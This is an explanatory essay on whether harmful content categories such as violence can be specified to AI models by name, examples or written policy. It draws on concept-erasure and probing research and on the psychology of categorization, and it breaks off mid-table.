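# Whether harmful categories can be specified by naming them to a model

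## What does it mean to specify a harmful category by naming it?

Developers who want to keep an AI model away from a kind of content, such as violent images or instructions for fraud, cannot list every instance in advance, so they give the model something short to stand for the whole kind. This named target may be a word, a page of rules, or a pattern of numbers taken from inside the model. The kind of content it stands for is a category, meaning a set of things that people group together. Categories have both typical and borderline members, and whether an act belongs can depend on where it takes place. A short target may therefore leave out things that people consider harmful or include things they consider harmless.

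### The word, the category and the cases

The word "violence" names a category, which is the grouping people have in mind when they use the word. The cases are the particular photographs, sentences or requests that fall under that category. Philosophers have terms for part of this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* calls what a term means its intension and the things it designates its extension. To explain the logician Rudolf Carnap, the entry gives the example of "human" and "featherless biped", which apply to exactly the same beings but differ in meaning, because a world could contain featherless bipeds that are not human.

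In a test set made up of stabbings and picnics, "contains blood" and "is violent" may pick out the same images. A model that detects blood instead of violence would then get a perfect score, and the developer wouldn't see the mistake. Adding a photograph of a surgical operation would expose it, because the image contains blood but isn't violent.

Users' prompts can also lead to harmful images without naming anything harmful. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 4,703 real prompts likely to produce inappropriate images in Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts toxic, but detectors flagged 39% of the resulting images as inappropriate. The detectors tended to flag too much, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, a filter on bad words would have let most of these prompts through.

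### Embeddings, directions and cosine similarity

A model represents each word, text or image as a list of numbers called an embedding. Many image generators take their text embeddings from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that the standard measure of how well the two match is cosine similarity. This measure treats each list as an arrow. It is the sum of the products of the lists' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

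Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, where the first rises with visible gore and the second with hostility between people. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and nobody labels them this clearly.) "Violence" is at (4, 3), "blood" at (5, 0), "riot" at (0, 5) and "surgery" at (4, −3), with a negative second number because surgeons cooperate. Each vector has length 5, so the similarity of "violence" and "riot" is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6, and that of "violence" and "surgery" is (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28. With "violence" as the target and a cut-off of 0.5, the category includes "riot" and excludes "surgery". If the target is "blood" instead, the similarity is 0.8 for "surgery" and 0 for "riot", so the same cut-off wrongly includes "surgery" and excludes "riot".

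An activation is a similar list of numbers, which a model computes at one of its layers while it processes an input. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the language models that Tsatsos (2026) studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, each list has 4,096 numbers. A direction is a line through the space of embeddings or activations along which researchers assume some property varies. The hypothesis that language models encode high-level concepts as such lines is widely held, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). A lot of safety work relies on this idea, though it remains a hypothesis.

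### Three ways of naming

The most literal target is the embedding of the name. Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove a little at each step, guided by the prompt's embedding. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) start with only a short description of the unwanted concept. Their method runs a frozen copy of the model twice on the same partly denoised image, once with the description and once with no text, and treats the difference between the two noise predictions as the concept's contribution. It then trains a second copy to move in the opposite direction. Schramowski and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and subtract a similar contribution while the image forms. Their target is a string of twenty terms, including "violence", "blood", "weapons" and "cruelty". Other methods edit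 the weights in a single calculation. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) sorts embeddings into concepts to erase, concepts to retain, and anchors, which replace the erased concepts. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), a matrix W carries text embeddings into the image generator, and the method looks for a change Δ such that (W + Δ) times the target is close to W times the anchor, while Δ times each retained concept stays close to zero.

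After choosing a name, the developer still has to decide whether the edit should apply only when a prompt uses that name or whenever the model would generate what it refers to. Gandikota and colleagues tuned the layers that respond to the prompt's text when they wanted to remove a painter's style only from images whose prompts name the painter. They tuned the other layers to remove nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

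A developer can also name a category by giving examples of it. *SafeSteer* (2025) runs a language model on unsafe texts from one harm category and on paired safe texts, then subtracts one group's average activations from the other's to get the category's direction. Steering adds this direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations as it writes, which shifts the output. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the same kind of information to score each activation, and it flags the input if the score passes a threshold. In the two-number example, suppose a developer labels two scenes violent, a stabbing at (5, 2) and a bloody beating at (3, 2), and two harmless, a picnic at (0, 1) and a football match at (0, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (0, 2), so the direction is (4, 0). Although the developer labelled the scenes for violence, the direction runs along gore alone,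 because the two groups happened to be equally hostile on average. Multiplying each scene by this direction therefore gives the riot a score of 0 and the surgical operation a score of 16.

The remaining way is to write a rule in ordinary language and have a model apply it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that take a written policy and a piece of content, and return a classification with the reasoning behind it. A conventional classifier infers the boundary from thousands of examples that people labelled using the policy, but is not given the policy itself. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates and what does not, and short examples from near the boundary. It advises against words like "generally" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a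 person. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, wrote such a rule for judging violence in images, with four labels: not relevant, safe, partial and full. A gun aimed at someone is labelled "full" even without visible gore, as is a terrified face with a weapon nearby, while a calm soldier is labelled "safe". This rule specifies much more of the category than a single word does, though the model must still interpret phrases such as "aggressive framing".

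### Misses and overreach

A specification can fail through a miss, where it does not cover something people consider harmful, or through overreach, where it suppresses or flags something people consider harmless. Research on erasure usually makes a similar distinction. For video generators, *CleanVideo* (2026) requires that a prompt containing the unwanted concept produce what it would with a neutral substitute, and that every other prompt produce what it did before. Both conditions are defined in terms of the named concept, so a model could meet them for the word "blood" and still generate riots when the developer wanted no violence.

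The table below applies a deliberately crude specification, "suppress scenes with visible blood", to ten cases. The verdicts in the second column are stipulated for the exercise and follow Kil and colleagues' rule on threats, soldiers and martial arts.

| Case | Do people count it as violence? | Visible blood? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stabbing | Yes | Yes | Caught |
| A gunfight, seen from across a street | Yes | No | Miss |
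| A riot | Yes | No | Miss |
| A veiled threat: a man toys with a bat as a frightened shopkeeper backs away | Yes | No | Miss |
| A hostage with a gun to the head | Yes | No | Miss |
| Surgery | No | Yes | Overreach |
| A boxing match, one fighter cut above the eye | No | Yes | Overreach |
| A war memorial | No | No | Left alone |
| A martial-arts class | No | No | Left alone |
| A soldier standing calmly at a gate | No | No | Left alone |

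The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that get through, here 4 of 5, or 80%. The overreach rate is the share of harmless cases that the specification catches, here 2 of 5, or 40%. Both rates are necessary. A specification that suppressed nothing would have no overreach and a miss rate of 100%, yet it would get five of the ten cases right, one more than the blood rule.

Both rates also depend on the collection of cases. If four more stabbings replaced the four bloodless scenes of violence, the miss rate would drop to zero, although the specification would be the same. A benchmark with mostly gory scenes can therefore make a poor target look good. The blood rule exaggerates a real problem. Cai and colleagues show examples in which existing erasure methods, aimed at violence, mostly suppress bloodshed and let gunfights and riots through.

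Kil and colleagues' rule does not mention boxing, but it lists blood or injury on a person among its signs of clear violence. A reader who applied that literally would classify the boxing match, with its cut boxer, as violent. The miss rate would then be 4 of 6, or 67%, and the overreach rate 1 of 4, or 25%. The same literal reading would also classify surgery as violent, which would reduce overreach to zero. These rates would change even though the blood rule would still suppress the same things.

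### Where the errors come from

An error can have at least three sources, and the rates alone do not tell them apart.

Naming a harmful category relies on what the model has already learned, so no choice of word will help if the model learned little about that category in training. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which adds no classifier and no training, has this dependence. They advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data, since the model would then have nothing to steer away from. What a model has learned may also be skewed. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a "body" from each of 50 countries, over 75% of the images for Japan contained explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. They attribute the gap to the images associated with the word "Japanese" on the web.

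The model may also have the category while the named target picks out something else, as the gore direction did in the two-number example. Cai and colleagues derived a set of directions from images generated with and without "violence" and looked up the nearest words to each. Several directions were close to expected words, such as "riots" and "slaughter". But one had "bartender", "waitress" and "bar" among its closest matches, and another had "stadiums" and "cheerleader". Steering an image generator away from those two could also suppress harmless scenes. In language models, Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded alarming. He concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm. That seems right, although the "benign" labels came from the benchmark's own moderation process, and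 people may disagree about whether some of the flagged requests are benign.

Disagreement among people about what a category includes is itself a source of error. Schramowski and colleagues treat hate, violence and self-harm as three separate categories, while noting that what counts as inappropriate varies with culture and context. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) groups self-harm with violence because the images look similar, and omits hate because it is too subjective to judge without more context. If a detector for "violence" doesn't flag an image of self-harm that shows no attack on anyone else, that is an error under the second scheme but not under the first.

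In practice, disagreement between a model and people can have several sources at once. Kil and colleagues had 20 volunteers label generated images using shortened versions of their rules, then compared the majority verdict with that of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes in both images and text. The model's label, one of four options, matched the majority's for 75% of the violence images and 45% of the harassment images, with 40 images in each group. The low figure for harassment could mean that the model hasn't learned the category well, or that the written rule describes something slightly different from what the volunteers had in mind. It could also mean that the volunteers disagreed with each other, since each image drew only about four votes and the majority verdict doesn't show how close the vote was. More training might help if the model hasn't learned the category, and a more precise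 rule might help if it has, but neither would settle the images on which the volunteers disagreed.

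## How do people decide what belongs to a category?

The oldest answer, which psychologists call the classical view, is that people know a definition for each category and check new things against it. The definition lists features that are individually necessary, meaning that nothing belongs if it lacks one, and jointly sufficient, meaning that anything with all of them belongs. Some words work this way. A grandmother is any woman whose son or daughter is a parent, whether or not she has white hair. Medin and Schaffer (1978) explain in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* that, on this view, every member represents its category equally well because it has all the defining features. If harmful categories had definitions like this, a developer would only need to find each definition and write it down.

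Most everyday categories have proved hard to define by features that every member has and nothing else does. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives the example of defining a dog as a four-legged animal that barks, which leaves out a dog that has lost a leg or stopped barking. The features that every dog does have, such as blood, don't help, because people have them too.

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the things a word covers need not share a defining feature. Chess, football and throwing a ball against a wall are all games, yet it is hard to name anything they share that other activities lack. He suggested that a family resemblance links them instead. In a simple case, four items have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature is common to all four.

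### Typical and less typical members

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, were the first to test this idea on ordinary categories. They began with typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Eleanor Rosch had already asked people to rate 50 to 60 members of each of several categories on a seven-point scale for how well each fitted their idea or image of the category's name. In her instructions for a similar task, she distinguished this from liking, since someone may prefer to own a Pekinese and still think a retriever is a better example of a dog.

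For their first experiment, Rosch and Mervis chose 20 items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), ranging from the best examples to the worst. They gave 400 students six items each and a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, so 20 students described each item. Two judges removed attributes that were plainly false and added ones that students had listed for one item but overlooked for another. Each attribute's weight, from 1 to 20, was the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. In the four-item example, B, C and D each have a weight of 2, while A and E each have a weight of 1, so BC and CD score 4, and AB and DE score 3.

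The attributes the students listed supported Wittgenstein's view. In four of the six categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 items, and in the other two, none was. Family resemblance also predicted typicality very well. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

Among the weapons Rosch and Mervis studied, gun, knife, sword, bomb and hand grenade were the most typical, and poison, scissors, words, foot and screwdriver were the least. The top five had nine attributes in common and the bottom five had none. For vehicles the counts were 36 and 2. People who heard about the results often insisted that the members of a category must share many attributes, even when they couldn't think of one without exceptions. Rosch and Mervis suspected that hearing a category's name made people think of its best examples,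 which do have a lot in common. A developer who defines weapons by what the obvious ones share, or averages a model's activations over a few of them, could make the same mistake. The resulting target would fit guns and swords but miss things like poison.

Typical members should also have little in common with other categories. To test this indirectly, Rosch and Mervis asked another 400 students to write down three categories for each item. The more typical an item was, the more its expected category dominated the answers, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.83. A screwdriver, for example, is presumably seen as a tool much more than as a weapon. The pattern also held for photographs of narrower categories such as cars and chairs. Natural categories allow only correlations, so Rosch and Mervis also built artificial categories out of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped.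 People learned strings more easily, identified them faster and rated them as more typical when the strings shared more letters with their own category and fewer with the contrasting one.

### Borderline cases

Typicality ratings don't show where a category stops, so McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to decide whether an item belonged to a category, for 540 pairs such as apple and fruit. The students later judged all 540 pairs again, and a separate group of 24 rated the pairs for typicality. Nearly everyone accepted a chair as furniture and rejected a cucumber, both times. For items of middling typicality, such as bookends, the students disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. *Nature of Categories* reports that up to 22% of answers changed for borderline items.

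Later accounts differ on how long the students waited between sessions. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, give four weeks, and the textbook chapter gives two weeks. It seems unlikely that the students' knowledge of furniture grew much in either interval.

McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and nonmembers. Membership is graded, meaning that a thing can belong to a category to some degree. Differences between people's definitions don't explain why the students also disagreed with themselves. If each person had a definition and stuck to it, a developer could collect the definitions and choose one. But someone who accepts bookends as furniture in one session and rejects them in the next either has no fixed definition or doesn't apply it consistently.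 Some of the error that a developer measures against people's labels will therefore come from people's own inconsistency.

### From similarity to a yes or no

Prototype theory offers an explanation for both typicality and borderline cases. A prototype is a summary of a category's typical features, and people judge a new item by how similar it is to that summary. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) defends a version with three parts: a set of attributes describing an average or idealized member, a way to measure how closely an item matches them, and a threshold above which the item counts as a member. The attributes can include ones that aren't visible, such as what a thing is for, where it came from, or who its parents were. The prototype need not match any real member.

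If typicality ratings and yes-or-no answers both depend on this similarity, then the chance of a yes should rise smoothly with typicality. Hampton tested this on McCloskey and Glucksberg's published data, using 482 items in 17 categories. He first adjusted the ratings because some lists contained more true members than others. Typicality alone then accounted for about 86% of the variation in how often people said yes. His fitted equation was

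z = −2.91 + 0.57 × adjusted typicality,

where z converts to a probability through the normal curve. By this equation, an item with an adjusted rating of 4 has about a 26% chance of a yes, an item at 5.1 has an even chance, and an item at 7 has about 86%. There is no point on the scale at which the answer suddenly flips.

Easy cases inflate a correlation like this, since almost nobody thinks a car is an animal. Hampton therefore repeated the comparison using only the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people had accepted as category members. The correlation between predicted and observed answers was still 0.85.

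A similarity score with a cut-off, like the cosine example in the previous section, has the same basic design, except that a program's cut-off stays fixed while a person's seems to shift from one occasion to the next. Even a model that matched the human prototype exactly would give a single answer where people split 60 to 40.

Typicality ratings alone would not have established any of this, because a category can have better and worse examples without having degrees of membership. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) asked people to rate odd numbers for typicality. People rated 3 a better odd number than 447, yet they also said that a number either is odd or isn't.

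I think of this objection as decisive against any argument from ratings alone.

It weakens McCloskey and Glucksberg's conclusion much less, because that conclusion came from yes-or-no answers. Presumably few people would accept 447 as odd one month and reject it the next. Hampton concedes that prototype theory doesn't cover terms such as "prime number" and "grandmother", because explicit definitions settle membership. His claim is about most everyday categories, which are much harder to define explicitly.

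He also offers an explanation for categories that seem to have sharp edges, such as birds. On his graph, birds follow the same rising curve as everything else, but hardly any items have middling typicality. People may agree about birds because there are few borderline birds, rather than because they share a definition. The previous section's test set of stabbings and picnics also lacks borderline cases.

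### Where typicality and membership part ways

Thirty-six items, about 7.5% of the total, clearly did not fit Hampton's curve. People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. They rated orange juice as fairly typical of fruit and fever as fairly typical of disease, apparently because of a strong association, but were reluctant to say that either belonged to the category.

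To find out why, Hampton asked 20 students about each item on the lists. They marked words or things they didn't know, items that were members only "technically speaking", items that were technically not members, and items that were really a part or property of something else. All of these helped explain the exceptions. For man-made objects, membership in a rival category mattered too. Hampton suggests that people may call a hammer quite a typical weapon, since it has everything needed to work as one, and still prefer to class it as a tool. A filter that scored similarity to weapons would flag the hammer, which many people would consider overreach.

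Appealing to a technical definition did not bring students into agreement about fish. Some marked sharks, seahorses and tadpoles as fish only technically speaking, while others marked the same animals as technically not fish. They may have believed that biology has a rule without knowing what it is, or they may have used both answers to mean "borderline".

### Categories as remembered examples

Exemplar theory holds that people can categorize things without the summary of a category that prototype theory assumes they form. They can rely instead on exemplars, which are individual members of the category that they remember. In Medin and Schaffer's theory, a new item calls to mind the stored exemplars most like it. The evidence that the item belongs to a category is its total similarity to that category's exemplars, divided by its total similarity to all exemplars.

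Robert Nosofsky extended this to features that vary continuously, in what psychologists call the generalized context model. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, places each exemplar at a point in a psychological space and lets similarity fall off exponentially with distance. With equally frequent exemplars, the probability of answering A is

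P(A) = (sum of exp(−c × distance) over A's exemplars) ÷ (sum of exp(−c × distance) over all exemplars).

The number c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the example below, category A has exemplars at 1, 2 and 9 on a line, category B has exemplars at 5, 6 and 7, the new item is at 8.5, and c is 1.

| Exemplar | Category | Distance from 8.5 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7.5 | 0.0006 |
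| 2 | A | 6.5 | 0.0015 |
| 9 | A | 0.5 | 0.6065 |
| 5 | B | 3.5 | 0.0302 |
| 6 | B | 2.5 | 0.0821 |
| 7 | B | 1.5 | 0.2231 |

The similarities add up to about 0.609 for A and 0.335 for B, so P(A) is 0.609 / 0.944, or about 0.64. A prototype model that uses averages picks B instead, because 8.5 is closer to B's average of 6 than to A's average of 4. The exemplar model favours A because of a single close neighbour at 9.

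This result depends on c. If c is 0.2, distant exemplars count for more and P(A) drops to about 0.43, so the exemplar model also gives B the higher probability. Medin and Schaffer describe forgetting similarly, as a loss of distinctiveness that makes stored items seem more alike.

A single direction also can't separate the two categories in this example, because no one cut-off on the line puts 1, 2 and 9 on one side and 5, 6 and 7 on the other. A developer who computed a direction from the two averages and placed the threshold halfway between them, at 5, would misclassify the exemplar at 9 even though it helped set the direction. In 1998, however, Hampton knew of no direct evidence that natural categories commonly have this kind of shape, and said that such evidence would count heavily against the view that people categorize by similarity to a prototype.

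Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model also multiplies similarities across features, whereas prototype models usually add them. A mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but one large difference, that it isn't alive, can bring the product close to zero. Multiplying also gives more weight to close matches. If each mismatched feature has a similarity of 0.3 and each matching feature has a similarity of 1, an item that differs from one exemplar in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.3 + 0.3³ = 0.327. An item that differs from both in two features has a total of only 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. Both items have four mismatches, so a model that adds up mismatches treats them alike.

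Medin and Schaffer tested this difference in four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, and their theory consistently fitted people's answers better than the additive models did. It also accounts for a finding that had seemed to favour prototypes. People who learn a category from distorted versions of a pattern often classify the original very well, although they have never seen it. An exemplar model predicts this because the original is close to many of the stored distortions.

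Nosofsky reanalysed a similar result, in which people had learned to assign descriptions of individuals to two clubs. People were most confident about the club membership of the two prototypes, which they had never seen, but most confident of recognizing descriptions they had seen often. Other researchers had taken this as evidence that people store both examples and abstractions. Nosofsky's model stored only examples and had one adjustable number, yet its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the ranking of people's classification ratings and at 0.94 with the ranking of their recognition ratings.

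These categories are artificial, and their range is narrow. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho report in *Categorization and Concepts* that at least 30 studies used the same arrangement of nine items, presented as anything from yearbook photographs to drawings of rocket ships. Researchers chose such arrangements partly to distinguish between theories. Memorizing the items is a sensible strategy when there are only nine. It is less clear that people memorize examples of "furniture" or "violence", which they have met in thousands of forms.

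Remembered examples can affect how people classify things even when they know a rule. In *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule*, Allen and Brooks (1991) gave people a rule that sorted imaginary animals into two kinds, according to whether an animal had at least two of three features. After practising on some animals, people made more mistakes on new ones that closely resembled a practice animal of the opposite kind, although the rule still gave the right answer. A reviewer with a clear written policy might be swayed in the same way by a case that looks like one from last week. The experiment used imaginary animals, so the size of the effect in content review is an open question.

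### Categories as explanations

Murphy and Medin (1985) argue in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* that both theories leave out people's understanding of causes. Any two things are similar in countless ways, and similarity alone doesn't settle which ways should count. In their view, an understanding of causes does. If a guest jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, others may conclude that the guest is drunk. Few people would list jumping into pools among the features of drunkenness, but drunkenness explains the behaviour.

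In the veiled threat from the previous section's table, a man holds a bat while a shopkeeper steps backwards. People see the scene as threatening because a threat explains why the shopkeeper is afraid. Neither holding a bat nor stepping backwards is violent in itself, so a specification that adds up visible features could miss the threat, however carefully a developer chose the features.

Lance Rips looked for cases in which people judge an object to be more similar to one category but a member of another. In one of his experiments, described by Hampton, people imagined an object midway in size between two categories, such as a disc halfway between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across such pairs, 63% judged that the object belonged to the category whose size varies, like the pizza, but 69% judged it more similar to the category of fixed size, like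 the coin. In another of Rips's studies, people considered a bird-like creature that hazardous chemicals had turned into something like an insect. They rated it as more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird.

Hampton answers the first experiment by arguing that categories can have different thresholds. A thing must be very close to the prototype of a quarter to count as one, while pizzas allow more variation, so an object can resemble a quarter more and still qualify only as a pizza. This seems a good reply, and it doesn't assume that people rely on a theory of pizzas. His answer to the second experiment is weaker. He points out that each person rated likelihood, typicality and similarity together, which may have encouraged them to give different answers for each, and that they had no way to say that the creature had changed category. But he accepts that such examples appear to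 break the usual link between similarity and membership.

People don't always follow the deeper explanation, though. Hampton had earlier asked people about an animal that was born to two zebras but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra. Some may have thought that a diet could change an animal's nature, but the result still counts against the view that parentage simply overrides appearance. Hampton suggests a compromise in which concepts can include causal knowledge and still have fuzzy boundaries. For harmful content, a named target may therefore need to capture both what a case looks like and what is going on in it.

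### Combined categories

The things developers want to suppress often have compound names, such as "violent images" or "instructions for fraud". Osherson and Smith (1981), in *On the Adequacy of Prototype Theory as a Theory of Concepts*, argued that prototypes with graded membership can't explain how such combinations work. They used the standard rule of fuzzy logic, under which a thing's degree of membership in "A and B" is the lower of its degrees of membership in A and in B. If an apple with stripes belongs to "apple" to degree 0.3 and to "striped" to degree 0.9, the rule gives it a membership of only 0.3 in "striped apple", even though it is an excellent striped apple. The rule also implies that something that is an apple to degree 0.5 is both an apple and not an apple to degree 0.5, although that degree should logically be zero.

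One reply is that people don't follow logic here either. In *Overextension of Conjunctive Concepts* (1988), Hampton had people judge items against single categories and later against combinations of them. Some people denied that chess was a sport but accepted it as a game that is a sport. They couldn't have answered this way if they required members of the combination to belong to both categories. Similarly, Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, found that 45% of people agreed that a man of medium height was both tall and not tall. Hampton explains the chess result by proposing that people merge the attributes of the two concepts into a new prototype and compare the item with that. This also explains the striped apple, which matches the merged prototype well.

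The objection still succeeds against the simple fuzzy-logic rule. Prototype theorists must also explain how attributes merge, which is not straightforward. Goldstone and colleagues give the example that people judge grey hair to be more similar to white hair than to black, but a grey cloud to be more similar to a black cloud than to a white one. People also think of wooden spoons as large, although neither spoons nor wooden things are generally large. They use their knowledge of the world to fill in what the separate words don't supply. Similarly, in the phrase "fake blood", "fake" removes most of what makes "blood" alarming. A developer who has checked a target for each word alone can't assume that it will work for the phrase.

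### Context and purpose

The categories discussed so far have more or less the same typical members each time. Lawrence Barsalou's *Ad hoc categories* (1983) showed that people can also make up categories on the spot, such as things to take from one's home during a fire, which might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. A goal unites these members, not a cluster of common features, and the dog has far more in common with other mammals than with the stereo. Barsalou gave people short scenarios and asked them to pick out the members of such categories and rank them as examples. He found typicality gradients as marked as those of ordinary categories, although he tested only a few of the endless possible ad hoc categories. Family resemblance among members is therefore not the only source of typicality. An average of examples also won't always help people identify new members, since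 averaging a child, a stereo and a blanket wouldn't help anyone recognize a passport as something to take.

Even for familiar categories, typicality shifts with the setting. Hampton and colleagues describe an experiment by Roth and Shoben (1983) in which people who had read that a bird crossed a farmyard then read "chicken" faster than "robin", although a robin is normally the more typical bird. Barsalou and a colleague found that people ranked the members of categories such as vehicles and foods quite differently when they took a suburban housewife's point of view than when they took a farmer's. Expertise has a similar effect. Taxonomists, landscape gardeners and park maintenance workers each sorted the same kinds of tree differently.

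Judgments of membership can also shift with the perspective people take. Braisby and Franks, in unpublished work that Hampton and colleagues summarize, asked people whether the word "egg" was appropriate for an Easter egg, which only looks like an egg, and for scrambled egg, which is egg but doesn't look like one. Appearance mattered more when people took the perspective of a sculptor instead of a biologist, or imagined talking to a four-year-old.

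Perhaps people disagree about borderline cases such as bookends only because nobody has told them the purpose of the classification, so each person imagines a different one. If so, a developer could remove much of the disagreement by stating the purpose. Hampton and colleagues tested this with eight categories of 24 items each, many of them borderline. One group of 20 students classified the items with no context. Another group read technical scenarios, such as classifying fish so that a government agency could monitor countries' ecological performance, or classifying furniture for tax. A third read practical ones, such as arranging fruit in a mail-order catalogue so that customers could find it. All three groups repeated the task three to four weeks later.

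Stating the purpose generally made no difference. Students who knew why they were classifying disagreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about as much as those who didn't. The technical scenarios did not produce tighter boundaries or make people rely less on typicality. Only one version changed people's answers significantly, and it implied a particular situation as well as a purpose. Asking people to talk through the task did not strengthen the effect of context either. The scenarios gave people a reason to classify but no criteria, whereas a detailed policy supplies both. Still, the result counts against the idea that people have a precise boundary in mind and only need to be told what it is for.

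## What kind of category is harm?

Harm has several features that psychologists found in everyday categories such as furniture. Some cases are obvious, others are disputed, and people can rank cases from more to less harmful. But whether an act is harmful can also depend on things that a photograph or a sentence may not show: what someone intended, whether the victim can suffer, and what would have happened otherwise.

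### How people rate harmful requests

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected detailed human judgments of requests to an AI assistant. They began with 5,692 existing test prompts and had DeepSeek-V3, a language model, write eleven versions of each, from completely benign (level 0) to unambiguously harmful (level 1). In a series about guns, level 0 is a question about the legal steps for buying a firearm in the United States, level 0.5 is a question about whether private sales with no questions asked are really untraceable, and level 1 is a request for a guide to smuggling and selling illegal guns. An algorithm then picked 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts to cover many kinds of harm.

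One hundred people in the United States rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. The researchers fixed only the ends of the scale, with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100. The raters placed everything in between according to their own values.

The ratings correlated fairly well with the intended levels (0.59). As a check, the study also included three plainly harmful requests, which averaged 92, and three plainly benign ones, which averaged 7. Raters disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm, which might come from a nursing student or from someone in crisis.

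The ratings resemble McCloskey and Glucksberg's results for categories such as furniture, except that here the disagreement is skewed towards the harmful end. DeepSeek estimated the levels, so people may simply place some of the prompts it put at 0.8 nearer the middle of the scale.

*PluriHarms* deliberately uses mostly borderline prompts. Levels 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 make up 64% of the target mix, and each extreme makes up 1%. The study can therefore show where people disagree, but not how often they would disagree about ordinary requests. Having few easy cases probably also lowered the correlation, since easy cases inflate correlations, as they did in Hampton's data.

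Li and colleagues had other models tag each prompt with the harmful actions it might lead to, the effects of those actions and the values at stake, to find out what made people rate one request higher than another. Ratings rose with signs of harm to children, self-harm and crime, and with duties of fairness and basic rights. They fell with signs of psychological harm, social harm, and cultural diversity and inclusion. The result for psychological harm means that, among these prompts, those with more of it received lower ratings than their other features would predict, not that raters approved of it.

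The prompts' features explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' traits, including age, education, politics and moral values, explained about 2%, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ones.

Most of the variation was bound to lie between prompts, because everyone rated the same 150 prompts and the prompts differed a great deal. Differences between people may still matter, since two people can have the same average rating and disagree about which requests are worst. Even with both the prompts' features and the raters' traits, a model explained only about 31% of the variation. Replacing the tags with a summary of activations from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, raised the figure to 39%.

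That leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of it may reflect values that the questionnaires didn't measure, and some may reflect raters' inconsistency. Unlike McCloskey and Glucksberg's students, Li and colleagues' raters judged each item only once, so we can't tell from the data whether their differences of opinion would last.

### A template for harm

Schein and Gray (2018) propose in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that the clear cases match a mental template people use to judge acts, in which an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable victim. In their opening example, which uses an invented verb, a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. Readers condemn the man without knowing what he did, apparently because the sentence includes an agent, a victim and some suffering.

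This template works much like a prototype. Acts match it to different degrees, and the theory predicts that closer matches will seem more harmful and immoral. Schein and Gray cite one of their earlier experiments, in which people quickly judged whether various acts were harmful. Their judgments took about 600 milliseconds for murder and rape, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. Judgments of immorality showed a matching gradient, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how negative each act seemed in general. Rosch and Mervis also found that people responded faster to more typical letter strings.

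Each part of the template is a matter of degree. People would condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old, but not a one-year-old who squashes an ant, because one-year-olds plan little and ants seem to feel little. People also consider the causal link, judging a drug company more harshly for raising the price of a life-saving medicine itself than for selling the medicine to an intermediary that raises the price.

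*Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* separates two of these parts. Participants rated how permissible an act was, with lower numbers meaning less permissible.

| | No damage | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| No bad intention | 5.86 | 3.48 |
| Bad intention | 2.32 | 1.29 |

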